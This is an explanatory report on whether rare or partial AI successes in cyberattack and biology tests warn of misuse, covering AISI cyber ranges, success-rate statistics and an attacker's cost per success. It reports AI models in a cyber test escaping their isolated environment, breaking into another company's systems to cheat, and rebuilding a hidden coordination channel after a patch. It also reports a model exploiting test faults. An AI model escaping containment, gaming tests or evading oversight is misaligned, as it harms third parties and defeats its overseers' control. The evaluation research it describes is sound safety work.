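# Partial and Unreliable AI Capabilities as Early Warnings of Misuse

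## What partial capabilities are and why they may be warnings

A partial capability is an ability that an AI system shows only on some attempts, or only for part of a task. For example, *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, March 2026) reported that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 had turned flaws in the Firefox web browser into working attacks in only two cases, after several hundred tries. AI systems improve quickly, so a model that seems to pose little danger because it almost always fails may be followed by one that routinely succeeds. The people who test AI systems, and the companies and governments that rely on their tests, must therefore judge whether a rare or incomplete success is an early warning of misuse, in which criminals, hostile states or terrorists deliberately use the same ability to do harm.

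Most of the evidence concerns cyberattacks, because these take place entirely on computers and testers can rehearse one from beginning to end. With biological weapons, by contrast, an AI system can help with the knowledge, but somebody still has to do the laboratory work.

### Two kinds of partial result

A capability can be partial in two ways. A system has intermittent success if it completes the whole task on some attempts and fails on others, for example by breaking into a test network once in fifty tries. It makes partial progress if it completes some of the steps without reaching the goal, for example by getting through the first six of ten stages every time and then stopping.

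An attacker can keep retrying a system that succeeds only some of the time, provided that failures use few resources and go unnoticed. Retrying helps little if the system always stops at the same point, because a human expert, another tool or a better model then has to supply the missing steps.

Averages tend to hide intermittent success. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), a Google technical report, reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro scored below the human baseline on average in tests of AI research tasks, but in two cases its best attempts beat the best solutions human experts had written. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence guided by more than 100 experts, describes partial progress in long cyberattacks. AI systems stalled partway through because they ran irrelevant commands, lost track of the state of the operation, or could not recover from simple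 errors without human help. The Firefox attacks were partial in both senses, because they worked rarely and only in a test environment without some of the browser's normal protections.

### The vocabulary of testing

Most such tests give a task to an AI agent, an AI system that uses tools such as a command line or a web browser to pursue a goal over many steps with little or no human oversight. An attempt is one run of the agent at the task, from a fresh start until it succeeds, stops, or runs out of time or budget. The success rate is the share of attempts that fully succeed under stated test conditions. The definition includes the conditions because the same model can score very differently with better tools or a larger budget.

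A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that would be seriously harmful in the wrong hands. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) distinguished it from an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model is prone to use its abilities harmfully. A model can pass an alignment evaluation and still be dangerous, because an obedient model will also follow a criminal's instructions.

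In computer security, a vulnerability is a weakness in software that an attacker could use, and an exploit is a working method of using it. The gap between them can be large. A vulnerability may at first only let someone crash a program, while an exploit makes the program do what the attacker wants. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker does not yet know about, and so has had zero days to fix. Many cyber tests are capture-the-flag tasks, a format from the training of human security specialists. The agent must get past a defence or find hidden information, and it proves success by retrieving the "flag", typically a short piece of text. Because the result is only pass or fail, an agent that came within one step of the flag gets the same score as one that never got started.

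### Where the idea of a warning came from

The proposal to use such tests as warnings took shape in 2023, when Shevlane and colleagues recommended that developers examine weaker models for early signs of danger before training a powerful new one, and try to forecast what the new model would be able to do. Worrying results could justify delaying the training run, or pausing one already under way. They also wanted tests to span a wide range of difficulty, so that researchers could follow an ability as it approached a dangerous level. The post announcing their paper, Shevlane (2023), is titled *An early warning system for novel AI risks*.

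The paper acknowledged several things that could go wrong. Some risks depend on the world outside the model. Some abilities appear only in larger models, so smaller ones are a poor guide. Others go unnoticed in models people already use. GPT-3, for example, had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason step by step could greatly improve its performance. People may also trust a reassuring result too much.

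Early the next year, OpenAI tried to build such a warning for biology. *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a trial with 100 participants, half of them biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience and half of them students. OpenAI randomly assigned each person to use either the internet alone or the internet plus its model GPT-4. The experts given GPT-4 used a special version that did not refuse dangerous questions. Everyone answered questions on five stages of creating a biological threat, from the initial idea to release, and graders marked the answers without knowing who had used GPT-4. On a ten-point accuracy scale, average scores were higher with GPT-4 by 0.88 points among experts and 0.25 among students. Neither difference was statistically significant, meaning that chance could plausibly explain it.

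OpenAI had intended the test as a "tripwire", a signal for caution and further testing. The trial showed how hard it is to decide when a result should count as that signal. Nobody knew how large an improvement would be dangerous, and whether the improvement was statistically significant depended on the method used. OpenAI corrected for making many separate comparisons, and noted that the difference would have counted as significant if it had assessed only total accuracy, without that correction. Standard methods guard mainly against reporting an effect that does not exist, but OpenAI argued that for dangerous abilities, missing a real effect may be much worse.

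Later in 2024, *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* extended the idea from a single company's tests to a system for reporting dangerous abilities. Its definition of these abilities drew on a US executive order that referred to "high levels of performance" at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public health. Read strictly, that definition excludes an ability that works once in several hundred attempts, although an early warning system should presumably cover it.

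### From a partial result to harm

A partial result is evidence of how a model performed in a test. Treating it as a warning of misuse means inferring that the ability will become reliable, that attackers will gain access to it and try to use it, and that defences will fail to stop them. Any of these four inferences could be wrong.

Suppose, for illustration, that each of the four has an even chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened. The chance of harm is then 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 6 percent, so an accurate observation in the laboratory can still be a poor predictor of harm. But this figure is for a single attacker. Once a reliable ability is in circulation, each new attacker adds another chance that an attack is attempted and that defences fail. If ten attackers each have an independent 25 percent chance of trying and getting through, the chance that at least one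 does is about 94 percent.

**The ability becomes reliable.** This may never happen, for instance if the early successes came from an unusually easy target, or it may happen quickly. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that nobody had reported a general-purpose AI system carrying out a real cyberattack from end to end, which they attributed to the systems' unreliability over long sequences of steps. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity test had escaped their isolated environment and compromised the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), recounts the episode. No human attacker had directed the models, so this was not misuse, but it shows that a judgement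 about what AI systems cannot reliably do may be outdated within six months.

**Attackers gain access.** A developer can keep a model private or release it with safeguards that stop users from getting harmful help, such as filters that block dangerous requests. But anyone can download an open-weight model's files and run it beyond the developer's control. Bengio and colleagues point out that attackers who do so can move their use of AI entirely offline, where no provider can observe it. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, add that a leak of a closed model's files would put attackers in much the same position as the people who test it. How much time people have to respond to a warning therefore depends partly on whose model produced it.

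**They try to use it.** Serious attackers need stealth and discipline, so they may avoid a tool that often fails. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) raises this objection but replies that many successful techniques, such as phishing kits (ready-made packages for stealing passwords with fake messages and websites), were unreliable at first but still worthwhile at scale. The reply is more convincing for crime against thousands of targets than for a single careful intrusion, where one failure can alert the victim. The gap between knowledge and action is wider in biology. OpenAI found that step-by-step instructions for dangerous work were already easy to find online, yet bioterrorism has been rare, probably because laboratory access and expertise are harder to get.

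Better attackers do not always do more damage. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) describes how experts assessed a late stage of an attack, when the intruder already has administrative access and is about to do the damage. The estimated chance of success was already 80 percent without further improvement, so AI could add little. The experts thought that attackers who failed at this stage would fail mainly because of the target's preparations, such as offline backups and a competent response, which greater technical skill would not overcome.

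How many of these obstacles remain also depends on the attacker. CSIS compares a harmful outcome to a gate, and an attacker's money, expertise, materials and access to the rungs of a ladder leading up to it. AI can add rungs, but every attacker already has some, and a state or criminal organisation has many. A system that can complete six of ten stages is therefore of little use to a novice who can do none of them, but it gives a skilled team all the help it needs if the team can already do the other four.

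### Tests, attempted misuse and false alarms

Warnings can come from tests or from attempted misuse. Tests can reveal an ability before anybody has misused it, which leaves the most time to respond, but they don't show whether anyone wants to misuse it. Attempted misuse comes later, but it shows that some attackers have both the intent and the access, so two of the uncertain links are no longer uncertain. In November 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, an AI developer reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80 to 90 percent of the work of an intrusion, while humans handled the critical decisions. This capability was also partial, but it was used against a real victim. Investigators can rarely tell from such reports how much AI contributed, and an apparent rise in attacks may only reflect better detection.

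For the most serious harms, the first successful misuse would come too late to serve as a warning. In *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*, OpenAI writes that it does not consider it acceptable to wait for a biological attack before deciding how strong its safeguards should be. Relying on tests instead means acting on weaker evidence and accepting more mistakes.

A false alarm warns of harm that would not have happened even if nobody had responded. A warning is missed when harm arrives without any earlier sign, or after a sign that nobody acted on adequately. The Hugging Face break-in seems to be the second kind of missed warning. According to one timeline that CSIS cites, models in training had used shared infrastructure to coordinate exploits and cheat some weeks before the break-in. OpenAI discovered this, patched the immediate flaws and resumed training. Within days the agents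 had recreated their coordination channel, which they later used during the break-in.

Many warnings are hard to classify as correct or false. If a company strengthens its safeguards after a test and no attack follows, the warning may have been false or it may have prevented an attack, and the outcome looks the same either way. In *Beyond the Binary*, a study of how intelligence services anticipate surprise, Ikani (2025) argues that warnings fall on a spectrum between full success and complete failure. A warning about AI could well identify the right ability but get the date wrong by two years.

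### Measuring present models and forecasting future ones

The phrase "early warning" covers both measuring what an existing model can do and predicting what a future one will do, two tasks that Barnett and Thiergart distinguish. Measurement sets only a lower bound on a model's abilities, because a model that fails a test might have passed with a different set-up. In one benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5 percent of software flaws of a common type. With new supporting software around the same model, the figure rose to 71 percent on a single attempt and 100 percent with several. Two successes in several hundred attempts therefore show that a model can do the task, but the failures are much weaker evidence of how often it would succeed for someone with better tools.

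Forecasting needs further assumptions. The usual method is to look for precursors, lesser abilities that should appear before the dangerous one, and to treat further development as safe until they do. Barnett and Thiergart describe how this can fail. A model may progress from the precursor to the dangerous ability between two rounds of testing. Or the expected precursor may not come first, for example because a single improvement produces both abilities together.

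Part of this criticism does not apply to intermittent success, which is the dangerous ability itself at a low rate. Nobody has to assume a connection between the sign and the danger, but how fast the rate will climb is unknown. Partial progress is a less certain guide, since models may take years to master the missing step or the next one may manage it. Neither sign removes the problem of the short gap. The practical response is to test more often once results begin to rise. After a marked rise in Gemini 2.5 Pro's cyber results, Google did this and sped up work on protective measures, although *Gemini 2.5* reports that no model had yet reached the level at which Google's rules would class it as dangerous.

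## How partial success is measured in cyberattack tests

Most capture-the-flag tasks test one skill at a time. A real intrusion takes many skills in sequence, over hours or days, and the attacker has to recover when something goes wrong. To measure this ability, testers use a cyber range, a simulated computer network where an AI agent can attempt a whole attack without endangering anyone. Much of the public evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tracked the cyber abilities of AI models since 2023.

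Isolated tasks have also become too easy for the best models. Before April 2025, no model could complete any of AISI's expert-level tasks. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 73 percent of its attempts at them, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that by May 2026 the model was solving the six longest tasks in the collection every time, even on a small computing budget. A test cannot measure further improvement once a model passes everything in it.

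An average over many tasks also doesn't show how reliably a model solves each one. A model that scores 73 percent could always solve about three-quarters of the tasks and never solve the rest, or it could solve every task about three times in four. In the second case, an attacker who kept retrying would soon succeed at any of them. Results from a range don't have this ambiguity, because every run attempts the same attack.

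For its earlier ranges, AISI reports both the number of runs in which the agent reached the final goal, which measures intermittent success, and the average number of steps completed, which measures partial progress. AISI can count steps because its designers planned the route through each of these ranges as a chain of weaknesses, in which getting past one lets the agent attempt the next.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

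The range with the longest public record is The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The agent starts with a connection to the network but no login details. It must find weaknesses, steal credentials, move from machine to machine and reach a protected database, as The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* describes. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack's 32 steps.

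Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, averaged 16 steps over ten runs and never finished. In April, Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and became the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, AISI tested a newer checkpoint (a later saved version) of the same model, which finished in 6 of 10. This order is favourable for early warning because testers could see from the step score that a model could get halfway through the attack before any model had completed it, and occasional completions came before frequent ones. However, the whole sequence took only about three months, and the last improvement came without a new model release.

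Much of the gain from Opus 4.6's average of 16 steps to the new average of 22 came from the three runs that the model completed. If each counts as 32 steps, they account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps completed in total. The other seven runs averaged about 18 steps, only slightly more than Opus 4.6, so the overall average is a poor guide to how far a typical run got. AISI's charts make the spread visible by showing the worst and best runs as well as the average. The best run matters most for an attacker who can retry, while the average is more relevant to one who has only one chance.

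Steps also differ in difficulty, so a model that has completed half of them hasn't necessarily done half the work. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, the open-weight model GLM-5.2, for example, reached step 7 with slightly less compute on average than any other model, kept pace with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11, and then stalled. Its results on the opening steps alone would have ranked it among the best models.

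The step where a model stalls does not show why it stalled. AISI points out that an agent may lack the technical skill for a particular step, or it may be unable to keep a long plan going. The difference matters for misuse because a human accomplice could supply a single missing technique and hand the work back to the agent, but an agent that loses track of what it is doing needs supervision throughout.

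AISI's other early range, Cooling Tower, shows how a failure can mislead. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes it as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, the kind of computer system that runs physical machinery. In April, Mythos Preview could not complete it. AISI warned against concluding that the model was poor at attacking industrial equipment, because it had got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the range and had barely been tested on the industrial part. A month later, the newer checkpoint completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts.

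### What ten attempts can show

A model that can sometimes complete an attack may still fail ten attempts in a row by chance. If its true success rate, the share of attempts it would complete in a very long series, is *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of ten straight failures is (1 − *p*)<sup>10</sup>. This chance is about 35 percent for a true rate of 10 percent, and 5 percent for a true rate of about 26 percent. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, a score of 0 in 10 is therefore compatible with any true rate up to about 26 percent.

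Three successes in 10 attempts could reflect good or bad luck, so the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to about 65 percent. If it were about 7 percent, three or more successes would occur only about 2.5 percent of the time. If it were about 65 percent, three or fewer would be equally rare. The table applies the same method to the results so far.

| Model | Range | Runs completed | True success rates compatible with the result |
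|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The Last Ones | 0 of 10 | 0 to 26% |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April) | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7 to 65% |
| Claude Mythos Preview (May) | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 26 to 88% |
| Claude Mythos Preview (May) | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 7 to 65% |

The intervals for the two Mythos Preview checkpoints on The Last Ones overlap heavily. If the two were equally capable and their nine successes had fallen at random among the 20 attempts, a split at least as uneven as 6 and 3 would still occur about 37 percent of the time. AISI would need about 40 attempts with each checkpoint to have a good chance of detecting a real difference between success rates of 30 and 60 percent. The newer checkpoint was probably better, since it also completed a range that no model had completed before, but the doubling from three to six successes is weak evidence by itself. A single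 run can change such a score substantially. The Decoder first reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts, and AISI's figure in May was 3 of 10, which is half again as high.

AISI acknowledged in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a March 2026 study of isolated tasks, that it had enough attempts to show that larger computing budgets raise success rates, but too few to estimate those rates precisely.

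Rare successes are the hardest to detect. A model that completes an attack once in 100 tries, roughly Opus 4.6's success rate in its Firefox attacks, has about a 90 percent chance of failing every run in a ten-run test. Ruling out a rate that high takes about 300 failures in a row. AISI puts the cost of a large run on The Last Ones at roughly $85 for Opus 4.6, so 300 runs would cost about $25,000. That is little compared with the cost of developing an advanced model, but the total would grow with each additional model and range tested.

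Recording the step each run reaches gives more information from a small sample than recording only success or failure. Ten runs that end at steps 14 to 18 got much further than ten that end at steps 2 to 4, although both sets score 0 in 10. This is the main reason to record steps when the true success rate is still too low to show up in a handful of attempts.

### Why a score can be too low

Even a very large number of attempts would only show how often a model succeeds under the test's conditions, and several common conditions lower scores.

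The computing budget is the most important of them. Testers usually measure it in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes, and stop a run when it reaches a fixed number. On The Last Ones, AISI allowed the leading models up to 100 million tokens per run, and Mythos Preview was still making progress at the limit. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no tested model completed The Last Ones with a budget under 30 million tokens. If testers had stopped every run at 10 million, they would have recorded no completions, even by the model that finished 6 times in 10 with a larger budget.

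AISI recommends reporting a curve that shows how the score changes as the computing budget grows. If the curve has flattened by the end of the runs, more computing probably wouldn't help. If it is still rising, the score is only a lower bound on what the model can do. Testers often keep a low cap anyway, because a constant cap makes older and newer models comparable. When AISI estimates how fast models are improving, for example, it caps each attempt at its isolated tasks at 2.5 million tokens. A score produced under such a cap is a poor basis for deciding whether a model is dangerous, since an attacker has no reason to stay within the cap.

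Token budgets and the number of runs also differ between models on the same chart. AISI ran Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview ten times each with up to 100 million tokens. It ran some earlier models, such as Claude Opus 4.5, only five times with that budget and did most of their runs with 10 million. Five failures in a row are compatible with a true success rate as high as 45 percent, so the older models may be able to finish even though they never did in these runs.

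A low score can also result from weak elicitation. Elicitation is the use of tools, prompts, computing budget and training to draw out what a model can do. AISI generally runs models in a simple scaffold, which is software that passes a model's commands to the computer and returns the results. In its March study, it added a feature that compresses the record of earlier work, because a model can hold only a limited amount of text at once and would otherwise lose track of a very long run. Without such a feature, a larger token budget may not help much. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models it tested in July, and says it probably underestimated them slightly as a result. Attackers can spend months adapting one model to one purpose, which few testers have time to do.

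Refusals are another source of error, because a model that declines a task scores the same as one that tries and fails, even though it might have been able to do the task without its safeguards. The open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's isolated tasks, and AISI got round this by asking again a few times. It is better to test capability on a version of the model without safeguards, which only the developer can provide if the model is closed.

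### Why a score can be too high

The features that make a range cheap and repeatable also tend to make it easier than a real target. The Last Ones and Cooling Tower had no defenders looking for the intruder and none of the defensive software that companies commonly install. The agent faced no penalty for actions that would have set off an alarm, so a clumsy attacker that tried everything could score as well as a stealthy one. The planted weaknesses guaranteed that a route to the goal existed. Runs also began after the attacker had gained access to the network, which is a task in itself in a real intrusion.

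AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once someone gave it access, but could not tell from the tests whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

Memorization can also inflate scores. If a task or its solution has appeared online, a model may repeat an answer it learned in training. AISI reduces this risk by keeping its tasks private, but it has published a detailed description of The Last Ones, so testers should be slightly more cautious about results from models trained since then. Prohibited shortcuts cause a similar problem. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that its measurement of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks depended heavily on how it treated runs in which the model had exploited faults in the test or broken the rules.

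Token caps and refusals make a model look less able than it is, while testing on an undefended network leads people to overestimate what the same ability would achieve elsewhere. These errors do not cancel out, because they affect different conclusions. A score of 3 in 10 on The Last Ones may be too low as a measure of what Mythos Preview could do on that network, and too high as a prediction of how it would do against a company with a competent security team.

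### Zero Energy

AISI responded by building harder ranges. The hardest so far, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure, as Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. AISI worked on it with the security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design.

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, Help Net Security's summary of AISI's technical report, describes Zero Energy, a cyber range that simulates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. The network has three separately administered parts, and its protections include automated software that guards individual machines, encryption or signing of internal traffic, and a dedicated computer for the most powerful administrator accounts. AISI told the agents to gain administrative control of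 the research part but gave them no hints about how. Unlike in the earlier ranges, the designers had not planted an attack route.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports a sudden jump in success, unlike the gradual rise on The Last Ones. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. Its successor, GPT-6 Astra, solved the range in all 11 runs it completed (an unrelated infrastructure problem cut short a twelfth), and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

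By the reasoning used for ten failures, 11 successes out of 11 are compatible with a true success rate as low as 76 percent, and 12 out of 12 with one as low as 78 percent. The success rate can't distinguish the two Astra models. Once a model almost always succeeds, time and cost are more useful measures of its progress. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

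A misconfigured router in the range made the task easier than AISI had intended. The agents could reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the company's outward-facing machines, though they still had no login details. AISI called this a position of "assumed compromise" (quoted in Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*). The next version will have two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside. Until AISI has run it, the fault's effect on the scores will be unknown. If breaking in from outside would have stopped half of the runs, a score of 100 percent would have fallen to about 50 percent. The comparison between models is more reliable than the scores themselves, provided that GPT-5.6 Sol began from the same position.

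Other features made Zero Energy easier than a well-run real network. It had automated protection but no people or AI systems responding to incidents. AISI had switched off a Windows feature that helps protect stored credentials because it worked poorly in the simulation. The machines also lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. The developer's cyber safeguards were off, so the results measure the models' capabilities rather than what a member of the public could get from them.

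Some of the differences could make a real attack either harder or easier than the simulated one. The simulated network was small, had no real users and contained none of the forgotten old equipment that builds up in most organisations. An intruder on a real network would have more to search through, but might also find more that was badly protected. The test may also have underestimated the models. AISI noted that better scaffolding, a larger budget or a human steering the agent could have improved the results, and it did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. This omission is especially important for partial capabilities, because an agent that cannot finish an attack alone may still finish it with help.

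### The missing intermittent stage

On the test The Last Ones, models went through a period of occasional success. On Zero Energy, AISI saw one model that never succeeded and two that always did. If dangerous abilities often arrive without a period of occasional success, such success will be an unreliable warning. However, there are several reasons to think the gap between the first Zero Energy model and the other two was narrower than it looks.

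Testers who see only finished releases, a few months apart, can miss a period of weeks when a model succeeds only some of the time. AISI has reported results for only three models, all from OpenAI. METR published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, and according to *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”*, from cursdeguvernare.ro, GPT-6 Astra came out about five months after April. OpenAI must have trained many intermediate versions in the roughly three months between, and some might have solved the range occasionally. On The Last Ones, the checkpoints that scored 3 in 10 and 6 in 10 were versions of a single model.

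Small samples also make the contrast less certain. A model that failed 12 times in a row could still have a true success rate of up to 22 percent, and a model that succeeded 11 times in a row may still fail one time in five. The true change could therefore have been from occasional to usual success.

The computing budget also affects how reliably a model appears to succeed. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens. Had AISI stopped every run at 50 million, the limit it has used for its more generous tests of isolated tasks, at least 6 of the 12 successes would have counted as failures, and the same model would have appeared to succeed at most half the time.

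To pass Zero Energy, an agent had to submit the correct password hash, a scrambled form of a password, for one administrator account, according to cursdeguvernare.ro. The scoring was therefore all or nothing, as in a capture-the-flag task. Scoring each step might have shown that GPT-5.6 Sol had already completed most of them.

In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models, compared GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on short tasks that each test a single skill. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 94 percent on simulated network attacks and 85 percent on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, while GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent on both. They were practically equal on evading detection, at 51 and 52 percent. Differences as large as those on the first two skills can decide the outcome of a long attack. As a rough illustration, an agent that gets each of 20 essential steps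 right 85 percent of the time, and cannot correct mistakes, would complete all 20 only about 4 percent of the time.

But AISI's observations suggest another explanation. It reported that the Astra models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, none of which it had seen in its earlier ranges. If Zero Energy could be solved only this way, GPT-5.6 Sol may have lacked an essential ability, and more attempts would not have helped. Irregular's short tasks might not reveal such a difference, because each tests only part of an attack.

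Step scores could help decide between these explanations, but they are harder to construct for Zero Energy than for The Last Ones. Zero Energy has no planted route, so there is no agreed list of steps. Testers would have to choose milestones that any successful attack must pass, such as obtaining a first set of credentials or taking control of a first machine in the research network. They could easily choose badly. For example, if AISI had awarded points for breaking into the outward-facing machines, the router fault would have let a successful run skip that milestone.

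Given sensible milestones, the most informative evidence would be where GPT-5.6 Sol's failed runs ended. If they ended at many different points, the model could probably do each part of the attack but not all of them in one run, and occasional successes were likely to follow. If they all ended at the same obstacle, the model lacked a skill, and its failures gave little indication of how soon a successor would acquire it.

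## What an unreliable tool is worth to an attacker

A commercial product that worked three times in ten would find few buyers, because customers need it to work every time and the seller is held responsible for its failures. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues argue in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) that even an agent that succeeds on 90 percent of tasks, but fails unpredictably on the rest, may be a useful assistant but is unacceptable for unsupervised work. An attacker, however, often needs only one success and doesn't have to compensate anyone for the failures. The value of an unreliable tool to an attacker therefore depends mainly on the resources each attempt takes and how much each failure reveals.

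### One success or all of them

Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and that the attempts are independent, so the result of one has no bearing on the next. As in the earlier calculation for ten runs, *k* attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>. The chance of at least one success, which researchers call pass@k, is everything that remains:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>

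The chance that all *k* attempts succeed is *p*<sup>*k*</sup>, which falls quickly as *k* grows, while the chance of at least one success rises. At *p* = 0.3, the rate at which AISI first saw Mythos Preview complete The Last Ones, three attempts give a 66 percent chance of at least one success and a less than 3 percent chance that all three succeed. With ten attempts, the first figure rises to 97 percent and the second falls to about 1 in 170,000.

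An airline whose agent handles refunds needs every refund to be right, and an agent with a 90 percent success rate has only a 35 percent chance of handling ten requests without an error. A thief looking for a way into a system needs only one attempt to succeed, so the relevant measure is pass@k, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts. For that chance to reach 95 percent, the thief needs about 9 attempts if each has a 30 percent chance of success and about 300 if each has a 1 percent chance.

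Some attacks need a reliable tool, as the airline does. A saboteur who wants to disable three networks at the same moment with a tool that works 30 percent of the time has less than a 3 percent chance of success.

### Cost per success

The same assumptions give the average number of attempts needed for one success, *N*. The attacker always makes a first attempt, and with probability 1 − *p* it fails and the attacker starts over. So *N* = 1 + (1 − *p*)*N*, which gives *N* = 1/*p*. If each attempt costs *c*, the expected cost per success is *c*/*p*.

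Wiz Research and Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges* uses this measure. The two companies built ten websites with flaws modelled on real security failures and tested three AI models from 2025 on them. On three of the sites, the agents found the flag in 30 to 60 percent of runs, which the companies counted as solving them. Each run cost about $2, so each success cost roughly $3 to $7. The real flaws behind these three sites had carried bounties (rewards for reporting a flaw) of $5,000 to $27,500. When the agents had to search a whole domain instead of a single named site, they missed some of the flaws, and each success cost 2 to 2.5 times as much.

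An attacker can profit from a tool that rarely succeeds if attempts are cheap. CryptoSlate's *AI agents spend just $1.22 to shatter smart contract security* describes a test in which Anthropic ran GPT-5 against 2,849 smart contracts, programs on a blockchain that hold and transfer money. Each contract cost about $1.22 to examine. The agents found exploitable new flaws in two of them, a success rate of 0.07 percent, so each success cost about $1,738. The simulated thefts made an average profit of about $109 each. Two successes are too few to show that this would be a profitable business. By the statistical method used earlier for the cyber ranges, the true cost per success could plausibly be from about $500 to $14,000.

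An attack pays when *p* is greater than *c*/*V*, where *V* is the value of a success. *V* can be very large. CSIS's *Who Pays?* lists ransoms of $4.4 million from Colonial Pipeline in 2021 and $19 million from the law firm Weil, Gotshal & Manges in 2026. If an attempt cost only the $85 that AISI spent on a large run of Opus 4.6, a $4.4 million ransom would justify it at a success rate of 1 in 50,000. But computing is only part of the cost. Wiz Research and Irregular note that their figures leave out building the agent, fitting it to a target and paying any people involved. At $10,000 an attempt, the break-even rate would be about 1 in 440.

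The cost per success must also include the failures. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a search of the operating system OpenBSD that took a thousand runs and cost nearly $20,000. The run that found a 27-year-old flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run that would be. The search also turned up several dozen lesser findings, so an attacker who could use any of them would have paid hundreds of dollars per success, while one who needed the most serious flaw would have paid the full amount.

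### Knowing which attempt worked

These calculations assume that the attacker can easily tell a success from a failure. Without that ability, extra attempts may help little. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) had a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, answer the same mathematics problems many times. Raising the number of answers per problem from 100 to 10,000 increased the share of problems with at least one correct answer from 82.9 to 98.4 percent. But when two common automatic methods, one of which takes the most frequent answer, were used to choose a single answer to each problem, the same increase raised the final score at best from 40.5 to 41.4 percent.

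Exploits are unusually easy to check, because an automatic test can run one and detect whether the program does something it should not be able to do. Heelan (2026), in *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, used such tests on agents trying to exploit a previously unknown flaw in QuickJS, a small program that runs JavaScript. The agents produced more than 40 different exploits across six scenarios, and GPT-5.2 solved all six. On the hardest scenario, the successful run cost about $50, or about $150 including the other agents working in parallel. QuickJS is at least ten times simpler than the equivalent part of a web browser, so these prices do not apply to harder targets.

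Once an exploit passes the test, the attacker can reuse it without the model, so only the exploit has to be reliable.

Other results need human judgement. In AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, engineers had an AI agent review the source code of the institute's own research platform. The agent reported many flaws as serious, but a number of them turned out to be minor or impossible to exploit. This method took the least effort to set up but ended up using the most human time, because only the most experienced engineers could sort the reports.

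If checking an attempt costs *v*, the cost per success rises to (*c* + *v*)/*p*. With a $2 attempt and a 1 percent success rate, each success costs $200 if checking is free and $5,200 if each check takes $50 of an expert's time. The agent's own judgement is a poor substitute for a check. Rabanser and colleagues asked agents to rate their confidence after each task, and in a simulation of airline customer service, most models' ratings separated successes from failures no better than chance.

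### Attempts that fail for the same reason

The assumption that attempts are independent is the one most likely to mislead. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5 percent of the time with 2 million tokens and 30 percent of the time with 50 million. An attacker with 50 million tokens could make one long attempt or 25 short ones. The pass@k formula, which assumes independence, gives the short attempts a 72 percent chance of at least one success, compared with 30 percent for the long attempt. But like Mythos Preview's 73 percent average on expert-level tasks, the 5 percent may combine tasks that the model always solves with others that it never solves on that budget. About 8 percent of the tasks in AISI's study were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million. On tasks like these, all 25 short attempts would probably fail.

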